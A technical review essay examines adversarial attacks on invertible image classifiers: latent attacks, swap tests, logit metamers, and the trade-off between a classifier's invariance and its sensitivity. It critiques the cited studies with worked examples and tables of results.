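If every representation corresponds to an image, an attacker can edit the representation first and compute the image afterwards. Bai and colleagues tried this at the output of the last residual block, a vector of 3,072 numbers that they call the latent representation. Only the reflections and the leaky ReLU lie between this vector and the logits, so an attack doesn't need the compute-heavy residual blocks until it inverts them at the end to get the image.

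They first changed the logits alone and left the non-logit part as it was. They set the probabilities of the two leading classes to their average, then raised the second class slightly and lowered the first slightly. For example, if "cat" had a probability of 0.70 and "dog" had 0.20, both would move to 0.45 and "dog" would end up just ahead. The images produced by running the network in reverse were badly distorted.

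The second method, the w attack, keeps the altered logits $u'$ and searches for the non-logit part $w'$ that brings the latent vector as close as possible to the original. The third, the z attack, adjusts both parts at once. It minimizes the squared latent distance plus a penalty of $-\log(2p_t)$ times a constant, where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class. The penalty falls to zero when $p_t$ reaches one half.

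The table gives their results, with one column added: the latent change divided by the input change, both in $L_2$ distance.

| Attack | Accuracy left | Input change, $L_2$ | Input change, $L_\infty$ | Latent change, $L_2$ | Latent change, $L_\infty$ | Latent / input | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.98% | 1.73 | 0.031 | 25.34 | 5.44 | 14.6 | 0.008 |
| PGD | 7.71% | 1.52 | 0.031 | 23.93 | 4.95 | 15.8 | 0.319 |
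| Carlini-Wagner | 7.81% | 0.085 | 0.014 | 1.90 | 0.57 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| w attack | 0.00% | 9.57 | 0.881 | 0.059 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.078 |
| z attack | 18.66% | 3.23 | 0.483 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.049 |

The w attack is about 4 times as fast as PGD. The z attack is 6.5 times as fast as PGD and 915 times as fast as Carlini-Wagner. Bai and colleagues suggest that this speed could make adversarial training faster, but they didn't train a network this way.

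The w and z attacks change the image much more than PGD does. The w attack moves an image by an average of 9.57 in $L_2$ distance and the z attack by 3.23, compared with 1.52 for PGD. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change to any single pixel value is 0.88 for the w attack and 0.48 for the z attack, which is 28 and 15 times the usual budget of 8/255. Many of these images therefore fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example. The size of the change also varies a good deal between images. The z attack has a long tail of very large changes. In one set of five examples from the w attack, four are almost indistinguishable from the originals and the fifth is an obvious failure.

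The z attack compares less favorably with FGSM than with PGD here. FGSM takes a sixth as long as the z attack, leaves the network with similar accuracy, and stays within the budget.

### Why the inverted images change so much

Bai and colleagues based their latent attacks on the fact that, in an invertible residual network, the distance between two images is at most a constant times the distance between their latent vectors. A small latent change should therefore mean a small image change, but the table shows that this bound is weak when the constant is large. The z attack's latent change is 55 times smaller than Carlini-Wagner's, but its image change is 38 times larger. Each of these two attacks is best on the measure it tries to minimize.

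The ratios in the table suggest that the network stretches some directions in image space and squeezes others. The three pixel attacks change images along directions that the network stretches by a factor of about 15 to 22, while the latent attacks change them along directions that it squeezes by a factor of about 100. These are ratios of average distances, so they don't describe any individual image exactly.

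Suppose a network multiplies changes in one image direction by 15 and changes in another by 0.01. The inverse divides by the same numbers. A latent change of 0.05 in the first direction then corresponds to an image change of about 0.003, which is too small to see. The same latent change in the second direction corresponds to an image change of 5, more than three times the size of the PGD perturbations. Editing a latent vector without accounting for these directions will usually change it along some that the network shrinks, so the inverted image will look wrong even if the edit was tiny.

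The figures for the latent attacks are probably scaled down. Bai and colleagues give them "after normalization" but don't say what they divided by. The reflections preserve distances and a leaky ReLU normally shrinks them, so the last layers, as described, cannot turn a latent change of 0.035 into a change of more than about 0.05 in the gap between two logits. For the z attack to succeed with a change that small, the network would have to be split roughly 51 to 49 between its two leading classes on a typical image, which would be odd for a network with 90% accuracy.

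The figures for the other attacks may not share that scale. Multiplying the z attack's latent distances by $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, gives 1.93 and 0.57, which nearly match Carlini-Wagner's 1.90 and 0.57. This could be a coincidence, but if only the two latent attacks' distances were divided by $\sqrt{3072}$, their corrected ratios would be 0.34 and 0.60, not 0.006 and 0.011. Even then, the pixel attacks' ratios would be at least 24 times as large, so the stretching would still be very uneven.

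### What the swapped images can show

If the inversion is accurate, the swap test establishes that $w'$ differs from $w$. It is much less clear that an ugly picture means a large change in $w$.

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the network is approximately linear, and the changes in its outputs are $(\Delta u, \Delta w) \approx \mathbf{J}\,\delta$. Here $\mathbf{J}$ is the Jacobian of the whole network, from pixels to all 3,072 outputs, and it has an inverse. Define $e$ as the image change that would produce the attack's change in the logits and no change in anything else:

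$$e = \mathbf{J}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta u \\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The pair $(u', w)$ then inverts to the clean image plus a vector, $x + e$, and $(u, w')$ inverts to the attacked image minus the same vector, $x' - e$. The vector $e$ depends on the attack only through the change in the logits.

If the attack had left $w$ unchanged, $e$ would equal $\delta$ and be just as hard to see, so a visible $e$ next to an invisible $\delta$ does show that $w$ moved. But the size of $e$ measures how much an image has to change for the logits to move while $w$ stays fixed, not how far the attack moved $w$. In this approximation, two attacks with the same effect on the logits would produce equally distorted swapped images, even if one moved $w$ ten times as far as the other.

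The approximation also suggests that Carlini-Wagner pictures may be less distorted for two reasons. Bai and colleagues attribute the milder distortion to a smaller change in $w'$. Carlini-Wagner also stops close to the class boundary and tends to change the logits less, which alone would make $e$ smaller. The linear approximation is only a rough guide because the real distortions are so large.

The two-feature example from the previous section, with logit $u = x_1$ and non-logit output $w = 2x_1 + x_2$, shows the same thing in numbers:

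$$\mathbf{J} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{J}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the clean input be $(0, 0)$ and suppose the classifier changes its answer once $u$ exceeds 0.8. The attack $(1, 0)$ gives $u' = 1$ and $w' = 2$. Combining $u' = 1$ with the clean $w = 0$ and inverting gives the input $(1, -2)$, which is 2.24 away from the clean input. Combining the clean $u = 0$ with $w' = 2$ gives $(0, 2)$, which is 2 away.

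The step $(0.6, 0.8)$ also has length 1. It is harmless because it gives $u' = 0.6$, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. It also gives $w' = 2$. The swapped inputs are $(0.6, -1.2)$ and $(0, 2)$, at distances of 1.34 and 2 from the clean input. Both distances are greater than the length of the step, as they are for the attack.

| Step of length 1 | Change in $u$ | Change in $w$ | Distance of $(u', w)$ from clean | Distance of $(u, w')$ from clean |
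|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| Harmless, $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.6 | 2 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Random direction (root mean square) | 0.71 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

If we looked only at the swapped inputs from the harmless step, the reasoning of Bai and colleagues would lead us to conclude that the step changes both parts together. That would be true, but it would not be specific to attacks.

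Their failed first attempt at a latent attack is the closest thing to a control. Without using FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner, they changed the logits just enough to change the answer, held $w$ fixed, and got a badly distorted image. So in this network, changing only the logits distorts the image whether or not an attack produced the new logits. This also supports their main conclusion, because a perturbation too small to notice could hardly have changed the answer without also changing $w$.

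This kind of distortion arises partly because holding 3,063 outputs fixed leaves only nine dimensions in which the image can move. Even if the gradients of the logits had no special relation to those of the other outputs, the $\sqrt{d/m}$ estimate for attacks confined to a random subspace implies that a logits-only attack would need a perturbation about $\sqrt{3072/9}$, or 18, times as large as an unrestricted one. For the last feature layer of an ordinary network, the same estimate gave a perturbation only 9% larger. An invertible network therefore makes logits-only changes look unusually hard.

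### Measurements the study lacks

The most useful missing numbers are the distances $\|u' - u\|$ and $\|w' - w\|$. Bai and colleagues had both vectors for every attacked image, but their table reports only the change in the latent vector that $u$ and $w$ are derived from, so a reader can't tell whether $w$ accounts for most of the change or a small part. Their evidence for the swap test is a set of pictures. They don't say how many images they inspected, and they report no measured distance between the swapped images and the originals.

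The experiment also lacks the obvious control, random noise of the same size as the attack. With that control, experimenters would have to measure the change in $w$ directly, because comparing the swapped images wouldn't be enough. Noise hardly moves the logits, so the vector $e$ would also be small, and the swapped images might look normal even if the noise had moved $w$ as far as the attack did.

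The swapped images would be more informative if compared with ones made from a harmless change, such as a slight rotation or a change in brightness, that moves the logits about as far as the attack does without changing the predicted class. If both sets were equally distorted, the distortion would reflect the network's inverse and not anything particular to attacks.

Repeating the test on several networks would also help, because the vector $e$ depends on how a network arranges its non-logit outputs. In the two-feature example, both swapped inputs would be ordinary if the non-logit output were $x_2$. The fully invertible RevNets of *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* would allow the same test in a different architecture.

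### How stable the inverse is

For a single block whose correction has Lipschitz constant $L$, Behrmann and colleagues proved that the inverse stretches distances by at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - L}$$

At $L = 0.9$ this bound is 10. The bounds for successive blocks multiply, so ten such blocks could in principle enlarge a change by a factor of ten billion.

However, $L$ is probably lower than the setting of 0.9. In the original design, $c$ applies to each of the three convolutions in a correction, so at $c = 0.9$ the whole correction has an $L$ of at most $0.9^3 = 0.73$, and the bound per block is 3.7. This is still very weak protection in a deep network. The paper says in one place that its CIFAR-10 classifier has 54 blocks and in another that it has 39, and even over 39 blocks a factor of 3.7 compounds to about $10^{22}$. The original classifiers also rescale each channel before every block,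 which the inverse must undo too.

Such bounds assume the worst case at every block at once, and actual networks usually stay far below them. But at $c = 0.9$ they don't rule out a very sensitive inverse. With $c = 0.5$ on each convolution, the bound over 39 blocks would be only about 180. Bai and colleagues trained such a network, which reached 83.31% accuracy, and another with a constant of 0.1, which reached 65.72%, but they don't report swapped images for either. If the distortion largely disappeared in these networks, that would suggest the inverse is its main cause.

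A sensitive inverse can also fail outright, because computers round numbers and the inverse magnifies the rounding errors. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021) found this problem in several common designs in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*. Many of these designs use coupling blocks, which split the input into two halves, leave the first unchanged and use it to alter the second. An additive block only adds to the second half. An affine block also multiplies it, so its inverse must divide by the same factor. If ten blocks in a row each multiply the second half by 0.1, they shrink it by a factor of ten billion, and the inverse enlarges any rounding error by as much.

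Glow, an image generator with affine blocks, can fail to invert on data unlike its CIFAR-10 training images. In tests, inversion gave infinite values for every image of random noise and for 25% to 39% of the images in three collections of photographs. The same network inverted accurately on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, so accurate inversion on ordinary images does not guarantee it on unusual ones. Residual Flow, a generator built from invertible residual blocks, produced no infinite values on any of the eight datasets tested.

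| Architecture | Task | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Affine coupling (Glow) | Generating images | Fails on noise and on many unfamiliar photographs |
| Affine coupling | Classifying CIFAR-10 | Fails; infinite reconstruction error |
| Affine coupling with a stability penalty | Classifying CIFAR-10 | Stable |
| Additive coupling | Classifying CIFAR-10 | Stable |
| Additive coupling | Generating images | Stable, except after purely adversarial training |
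| Residual Flow | Generating images | Stable on all datasets tested |

"Adversarial training" in this table means training a generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones, and has nothing to do with attacked images. The unstable affine classifier shrank one direction to about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ of its length. This instability was not visible in its accuracy, which was 89.07%, close to the stable additive classifier's 89.73%.

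Behrmann and colleagues didn't include invertible residual classifiers like those Bai and colleagues used, because the classifiers' inverses are too slow for the application they studied. Residual Flow limits its corrections in the same way, so its results are encouraging. But generators of this kind learn by maximizing the probability of the training images, which discourages the network from compressing any direction too much, and a classifier's loss doesn't have this effect. Swapped pairs may also lie far from the network's outputs for any photograph, where a sensitive inverse does the most harm.

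The inverse therefore more likely distorts the images by turning a small edit into a large change than by failing numerically. Even a numerically accurate inverse can amplify an edit this way, and the results of the latent attacks suggest that this one does. One could rule out numerical failure by running the swapped images forward through the network again and checking that they give the intended $u$ and $w$, but Bai and colleagues report no such check.

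### Later and related work

The study is still a preprint, with one version dated December 24, 2020, and no replication of the swap test appears to exist. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) also used an invertible network to make adversarial examples and presented the method as new, but they aimed to make attacks harder to see.

One weakness of the swap test is that a classifier's training doesn't require every combination of logits and non-logit outputs to correspond to a natural image. An earlier method, from *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020), would avoid this by training a separate invertible network for the purpose. It starts with an ordinary classifier and an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses images and restores them. Given the classifier's representation of an image, the invertible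 network extracts from the compressed image whatever that representation lacks. Training pushes this remainder to look like the same random noise for every representation, so one can combine it with a different or altered representation and decode the result.

The decoded images are much closer to natural ones than those of an older method that ignores the remainder. For the output layer of AlexNet, the FID score, which measures how much a set of images differs statistically from real ones, was 27.4 for the decoded images and 352.6 for the older method's. Rombach and colleagues mention attacks among the altered representations whose effects their method can make visible.

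With this design, a distorted picture would be stronger evidence of a real mismatch between the two parts, because the network has learned to produce natural images from new combinations. But a natural-looking picture would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, because the method is designed to favor images that are likely under its training data and to exclude adversarial ones. It could therefore remove the small differences that an attack leaves in the non-logit part.

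## Changing the image while the logits stay fixed

The converse of the swap test keeps an image's logits and changes everything else. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* reported this experiment in 2018, two years before Bai and colleagues, and found that an image can turn into a picture of something else without changing its logits. The classifier's decision doesn't use the non-logit part, but that part can hold enough information for a second classifier to identify the class from it alone.

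### Logit metamers

The experiment required an invertible network that could classify ImageNet photographs. The additive coupling blocks in *i-RevNet* (2018) all have exact inverses, but its final projection onto the classes loses information. The fully invertible RevNet drops that projection and uses a fixed set of its outputs as logits. Its top-1 error on ImageNet, the share of images whose largest logit belongs to a wrong class, was 29.50%, against 30.43% for ResNet-18, one of the smaller standard networks.

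The paper calls the logits the semantic variables, $z_s$, and the other outputs the nuisance variables, $z_n$. A 224-by-224-pixel color image, the usual size for ImageNet, consists of 150,528 numbers, so an invertible network with 1,000 logits has 149,528 nuisance variables.

To combine a photograph of a dog with one of a truck, for example, one takes the logits of the dog and the nuisance variables of the truck and runs the network $F$ backwards:

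$$\tilde{x} = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_{\text{dog}}),\; z_n(x_{\text{truck}})\big)$$

The resulting picture looks like the truck, but its logits and its probabilities for all 1,000 classes are exactly those of the dog. The paper calls this procedure metameric sampling and the images it produces logit metamers. The word comes from color vision, where metamers are lights that look the same despite having different spectra.

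A great many inputs must share any given set of logits, since 1,000 logits can't determine 150,528 input values. Surprisingly, these inputs include plausible pictures of other classes, rather than just the original image and noise, and the method finds such pictures for almost any image. As with the swap test, training doesn't guarantee this.

The metamer differs from the truck photograph only in its logits, and it still looks like a truck. So changing only the logits doesn't always ruin a picture, although it did in the network of Bai and colleagues.

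### Spheres, and a network without an inverse

People have to judge what a metamer of a photograph shows, so the paper also used an artificial task with a known answer. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 100-dimensional space. Its class is the sphere it lies on, so its distance from the center determines the class. The network classified every test point correctly.

The researchers then took a data point and one of its metamers and plotted the network's decisions in the plane containing both. Although the network had a perfect test score, this plane contains a path from one sphere to the other along which its decision stays the same even though the class changes. A separate classifier, trained only on the nuisance variables, also scored 100% and did not fail along this path.

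*Adversarial Examples* (2019), a reader's published notes on the paper, objects that few practical classifiers are fully invertible, so the results may not carry over to standard ones. (The notes give the spheres 500 dimensions, but the paper used 100.) The paper addresses this with a gradient-based version of the test on ResNet-152, a large standard network. Because ResNet-152 has no inverse, the test adjusts an image's pixels step by step to bring its logits close to those of a different image. This also produced images with different content, but their logits matched only approximately.

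The ResNet-152 result is weaker evidence of insensitivity than it may seem. If the search starts from a truck and ends with an image that still looks like a truck but has a dog's logits, it has done the same thing as a targeted attack, except that it matches 1,000 logits instead of one target class. One can say that the network responds too little to the difference between dogs and trucks if one compares the final image with the dog, or that it responds too much to small changes in the truck if one compares the image with the original truck.

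### A classifier that uses only the nuisance variables

On MNIST, the classifier trained only on the nuisance variables had an error of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the logits. This is the only dataset on which it did better, and the gap is only five of the 10,000 test images, too few to call it more accurate. Still, it was about as accurate as the logits without access to them.

An invertible network's outputs jointly determine the image. For an MNIST digit, the network has 784 outputs, as many as the image has pixels, and ten of them are logits. The remaining 774 are the nuisance variables, and they would usually be enough to identify the digit. We should therefore expect them to contain class information unless training removes it.

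For invertible networks, the result rules out reading the swap test as evidence that the logits hold the class and the rest holds only background and grain, because the rest also contains class information. Features that an ordinary network has already compressed might contain much less of this information.

### An identity for class information

Mutual information, written $I(y;z)$, measures how much knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about the class $y$. It is zero if the two are independent. If $y$ is the result of a fair coin toss and $z$ reveals it, the mutual information is one bit.

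An invertible network loses nothing, so its outputs hold exactly as much information about the class as the image does. The chain rule for mutual information splits this total in two:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

The last term is what the nuisance variables add for someone who already knows the logits. It is not the same as $I(y;z_n)$, which is what the nuisance variables reveal on their own. Four cases with a two-class label, each class equally likely, show the difference, in bits:

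| Where the label is | $I(y;z_s)$ | $I(y;z_n)$ | $I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the logits only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In both parts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In the nuisance variables only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| In whether the two parts agree | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Networks trained in the usual way on easy data are close to the second row. The logits are enough for a correct decision, so the conditional term is almost zero, but the nuisance variables contain another copy of the label. Cross-entropy pushes $I(y;z_s)$ up but has no term for $I(y;z_n)$, so it doesn't remove that copy.

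The copy does no harm as long as the two parts agree. But if the logits depend on a cue that happens to accompany the class in the training data, and new data lacks that cue, the network moves from the second row to the third. The information needed for the right answer is still in its outputs, but not in the ones that determine the decision.

### Independence cross-entropy

The paper proposes a different loss, independence cross-entropy, which tries to move all class information into the logits. It adds a nuisance classifier $q_\phi$ that tries to predict the class from $z_n$, and trains the two against each other:

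$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the logits. In the second, the nuisance classifier adjusts its weights $\phi$ to predict the class, while the main network adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make that prediction fail. Another term encourages the network's outputs to be statistically independent of one another, which weakens the link between $z_s$ and $z_n$.

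The second term works through a known inequality:

$$I(y;z_n) \ge H(y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\big]$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before one has seen anything. The right-hand side equals the true information only if the nuisance classifier is the best possible. If it is weak, the network can push the right-hand side down without removing the information, by storing the class in a form that this particular classifier can't decode.

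A theorem in the paper gives a guarantee for data that differ from the training data. It rests on three assumptions:

- Training has removed all class information from the nuisance variables, so $I(y;z_n) = 0$.
- The change in the data does not raise $I(y;z_n)$.
- On the changed data, $I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$ is no larger than $I(y;z_n)$, which excludes the last row of the table.

Together they make the conditional term zero on the changed data. The identity then gives $I(y;z_s) = I(y;x)$, so the logits hold all the class information in $x$. The theorem as printed equates the information in the logits after the change with $I(y;x)$ on the training data, but the proof shows that it equals $I(y;x)$ on the changed data.

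The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. Commenting on an earlier version, *Adversarial Examples* points out that mutual information can't be negative, so the first two assumptions force it to be exactly zero after the change as well. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can put class information back into the nuisance variables. The guarantee also concerns information, not accuracy. If a change in the data swapped the logits of cats and dogs, the logits would still hold all the information about the class, but every answer would be wrong.

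The researchers tested the loss on two modified versions of MNIST, together called shiftMNIST. In both versions, the training images contain an extra cue that reveals the class, and the test images lack it. The table gives test errors for the fully invertible RevNet under each loss.

| Version | Cue in the training images | Test images | Error, cross-entropy | Error, independence cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
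| Binary | One pixel whose position encodes the digit | No such pixel | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| Textured | A type of background texture for each digit | Textures paired with digits at random | 73.71% | 59.99% |

In the invertible network, the new loss reduced the error by 22.36 percentage points on the binary version and by 13.72 on the textured one. This is a fairer test of the loss than the 38.33-point difference printed in the paper for the binary version, which compares the invertible network with an ordinary ResNet trained with cross-entropy. The ResNet's error was 73.80%, and the subtraction should give 39.07 points.

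The results fit the explanation. A single pixel is enough to bring cross-entropy close to zero, after which there is little pressure to learn the shapes of the digits. The new loss penalizes leaving the shape in the nuisance variables. However, the remaining errors are large, and the experiments with this loss cover only MNIST and its variants. They show that the loss reduces reliance on a planted cue, but they don't show that it protects a classifier of photographs against attacks.

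### Recognizable pictures from logits alone

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recovered images from their logits with some success, even though very different images can have the same logits. They trained a decoder that takes the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet photograph and 120 random numbers, and produces an image of 64 by 64 pixels. They also trained a second network to judge whether an image looked natural and matched the logits, and trained the decoder to produce images that passed both tests.

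The decoded pictures resemble the originals in color, texture and background, and a viewer could mistake many of them for the originals at a glance. They don't preserve whether an animal faces left or right, the exact position of objects, or the number of hockey players. Logits from an adversarially trained ResNet-152 gave closer reconstructions than logits from a standard one. Four people compared 64 pairs each and chose the adversarially trained network's version 76.5% of the time.

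The logits even contain information that softmax ignores. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so nothing in training encourages that constant to carry meaning. Yet in the adversarially trained network, adding one changed the contrast and sharpness of the decoded picture, and brightening the original photograph shifted the logits in a corresponding way. The effect was weaker in the standard network.

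Both findings can hold because they concern different sets of images. Let $S(z)$ be the set of all inputs with logits $z$. Within this set, a decoder trained on photographs learns to favor images that are common among photographs:

$$p(x \mid z) \propto p(x) \quad \text{for } x \in S(z)$$

For the logits of a dog photograph, $S(z)$ contains that photograph, slightly different pictures of similar dogs, and the metamer that looks like a truck. The decoder returns a dog because those logits nearly always come with a dog in natural photographs, and no photograph in its training data combined them with a truck. We can therefore infer a lot about an image from its logits if we already know it is an ordinary photograph, but much less if someone may have constructed it.

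Teterwak and colleagues' results support this account. When they kept the logits fixed and drew new random numbers, the decoder's pictures differed mostly in pose, size and position, and often in which way the subject faced. They also point out that an older method, which searches directly for an image with a matching representation, doesn't produce anything like a natural image unless the search also favors natural images.

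The decoder is also less faithful than its pictures suggest. When Teterwak and colleagues fed reconstructions of correctly classified photographs back into the classifier, the adversarially trained network gave them the same class only 54% of the time, and the standard network 49.3%. Many of the reconstructions therefore aren't in $S(z)$. They are likely images whose logits are, at best, near the requested ones.

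The same decoder shows some of what an attack does to the logits besides changing which one is largest. After FGSM attacks on the standard network, some reconstructions no longer resembled the original object. A fire engine, for example, changed color and shape. For the adversarially trained network, the reconstructions stayed close to the original even when the attack succeeded. The evidence is a handful of pictures, chosen from images on which both networks could be fooled.

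### Too much sensitivity and too little

FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner exploit a network that is too sensitive: the image still shows a dog, but the answer changes. Logit metamers exploit one that is too insensitive, since the image no longer shows a dog and the answer stays the same. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) describes both failures with two gradients. Let $\nabla N$ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the image and $\nabla O$ that of an oracle, an ideal judge who always gives the correct answer. Removing from each gradient its component along the other leaves two directions:

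$$D_{\text{inv}} = \nabla O - \frac{\nabla N \cdot \nabla O}{\|\nabla N\|^2}\,\nabla N, \qquad D_{\text{sen}} = \nabla N - \frac{\nabla N \cdot \nabla O}{\|\nabla O\|^2}\,\nabla O$$

A small step along $D_{\text{inv}}$ changes the correct answer without changing the network's output. A small step along $D_{\text{sen}}$ changes the network's output but not the correct answer. A network can have both weaknesses at the same point. For example, if $\nabla O = (1,1)$ and $\nabla N = (1,0)$, then $D_{\text{inv}}$ is $(0,1)$ and $D_{\text{sen}}$ is $(0.5,-0.5)$. If the two gradients were equal, both directions would be zero, so reducing one weakness doesn't have to worsen the other.

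Defenses often make a classifier ignore changes to what an image shows, because they don't have access to the oracle that gives each image's true label and use a distance instead. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) gives an example from ImageNet. Pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch changes the image by an $L_2$ distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that a viewer would hardly notice. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere within that distance will correctly ignore the noise, but it will also label the pineapple "goldfinch".

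A better distance would avoid the problem, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task of classifying images. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, giving any new image the label of the nearest known example would classify it correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues use a narrower definition than the metamer experiments do, because the perturbation has to stay within a fixed budget. The network's decision has to stay the same, but its logits can change. Without a budget the attack would be trivial, because any "8" that the network mistakes for a "3" would count as a successful attack on every "3".

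### The trade-off on handwritten digits

To measure the trade-off, Tramèr and colleagues changed MNIST digits within a budget so that people would see a different digit. Their program looked for an image of another class that was close to the original after a small rotation or shift, and moved the original toward it. They also edited some digits by hand, and 40 people labeled the results. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4, which is large for natural images but common in work on MNIST, people gave a different label to 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

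Networks trained to resist ordinary attacks agreed with people on these changed digits less often than an undefended network did. On examples that changed the human label at a budget of 0.3, the undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at the same budget never did. The exact percentages are uncertain because only about a fifth of the 100 automatic examples at that budget changed the human label. But accuracy on the altered digits also fell as the training budget increased, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable than the undefended one.

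The trade-off also undermined a defense backed by a mathematical proof. The proof guaranteed that, for at least 87% of test digits, no perturbation of up to 0.4 could change the network's correct answer. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the same answer even when the perturbation changes the correct label. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). People gave 37 of the 100 a new label, so a network that never changed its answer would agree with them about as often. On the handmade examples, the network agreed with people 12% of the time.

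Such rigid networks can still score well on ordinary test data, because some features predict the class and are harder to alter than the class itself. Tramèr and colleagues construct a dataset in which the sign of $x_1 = \pm\tfrac12$ defines the class and a second feature, $x_2 = \pm 1$, nearly always has the same sign. A perturbation of 0.6 can reverse the sign of $x_1$, and therefore the true class, but not the sign of $x_2$. Training for resistance to perturbations of that size therefore favors $x_2$, even though it only correlates with the class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels similarly predicts the digit 8 fairly well and is hard to change. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images made robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

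The trade-off applies to decisions, but the logits can behave differently, since two images can receive the same answer while the winning class leads by 10 in one and by 1 in the other. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which it was hard to find two images of different classes that had nearly the same logits in a robust network. Teterwak and colleagues obtained closer reconstructions from such a network, which is consistent with this result. Adversarial training may therefore make logit metamers rarer even as it makes decisions too rigid.

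It is less certain how much of this applies to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks resisted large perturbations. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, while the changes they cite as able to mislead people are about 25/255 or more. The trade-off should become relevant as defenses extend to larger budgets. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) addresses it by treating perturbations that preserve the correct label differently from those that change it.

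Other work has trained networks against both kinds of attack. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) confirmed that training against one kind leaves a network with little or no resistance to the other, and found that training on both gives a useful compromise. It used only 500 label-changing examples, all generated by one method. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh, 2022) replaced the fixed distance with a learned one and improved resistance to both kinds of attack in preliminary experiments.

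## How much of the change the logits can see in ordinary classifiers

Making swapped images and exact logit metamers requires an invertible network, and most classifiers aren't invertible. In an ordinary classifier, one can instead split the change in the last-layer features into a component in the row space of the final weight matrix $W$, which determines the change in the logits, and a component in its null space, which doesn't affect them.

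The most detailed evidence comes from Su and colleagues, who found that attacks on training images push the features in the last feature layer close to the average for a wrong class. This shift should be mostly in the directions that determine the logits, so the part of the features that doesn't affect the logits should change little. This is an inference from where the features end up, not a direct measurement, and it is much weaker for test images.

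### Splitting a change in the features

In the earlier toy classifier, where the rows of $W$ are $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, the null space consists of the multiples of $(1, -1, 1)$. If an attack changes the features by $(2, 0, 1)$, the split is

$$(2, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 0) + (1, -1, 1)$$

The piece $(1, 1, 0)$ changes the logits by $(2, 1)$, the same as the full change does. The null-space piece accounts for 3 of the total squared length of 5, or 60%. A random direction would have a third of its squared length in the null space on average, because the null space has one of the three dimensions.

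Chen and colleagues prove the general version for any linear layer. They call a perturbation harmless if adding it to the layer's input leaves the output unchanged. There are infinitely many ways to split a perturbation into a harmless and a harmful part, but the two parts are perpendicular in only one of them, which also has the shortest harmful part. If two perturbations have the same harmful part in this perpendicular split, they have the same effect on the output, however much their harmless parts differ.

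Adding any null-space vector to the features of an attacked image leaves the logits unchanged, so the attack still succeeds. Chen and colleagues conclude that the size of a perturbation doesn't decide whether it works. That is true when size is unlimited, but an attacker with a size limit still has to fit the part that changes the logits within it.

### Perturbations that leave the output alone

Most of Chen and colleagues' experiments apply this idea to images instead of last-layer features. If the first layer turns $n$ pixel values into $m < n$ numbers and its matrix has linearly independent rows, an $(n - m)$-dimensional space of image perturbations leaves the layer's output unchanged. They confirmed this count for the first convolutional layer of several networks on CIFAR-10, including ResNet-18 and VGG-16. They varied $m$ by changing the stride, which is how far a filter moves between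 positions.

Many first layers have only the zero vector in their null space, so any change to the image changes their output. This is usually true of a layer with 64 channels at full resolution, which has 65,536 outputs for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. For layers like this, Chen and colleagues compute the least harmful perturbation, which is the direction the layer shrinks most.

The table gives the root-mean-square change in the outputs of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of a small size $\varepsilon$ and for larger ones.

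| Perturbation | Size $\varepsilon$ | Size $8\varepsilon$ | Size $32\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 6.20 | 5.61 | 11.27 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.12 | 1.79 | 5.00 |
| Least harmful | 0.0003 | 0.0027 | 0.0105 |
| Harmless | below $10^{-14}$ | below $10^{-14}$ | below $10^{-14}$ |

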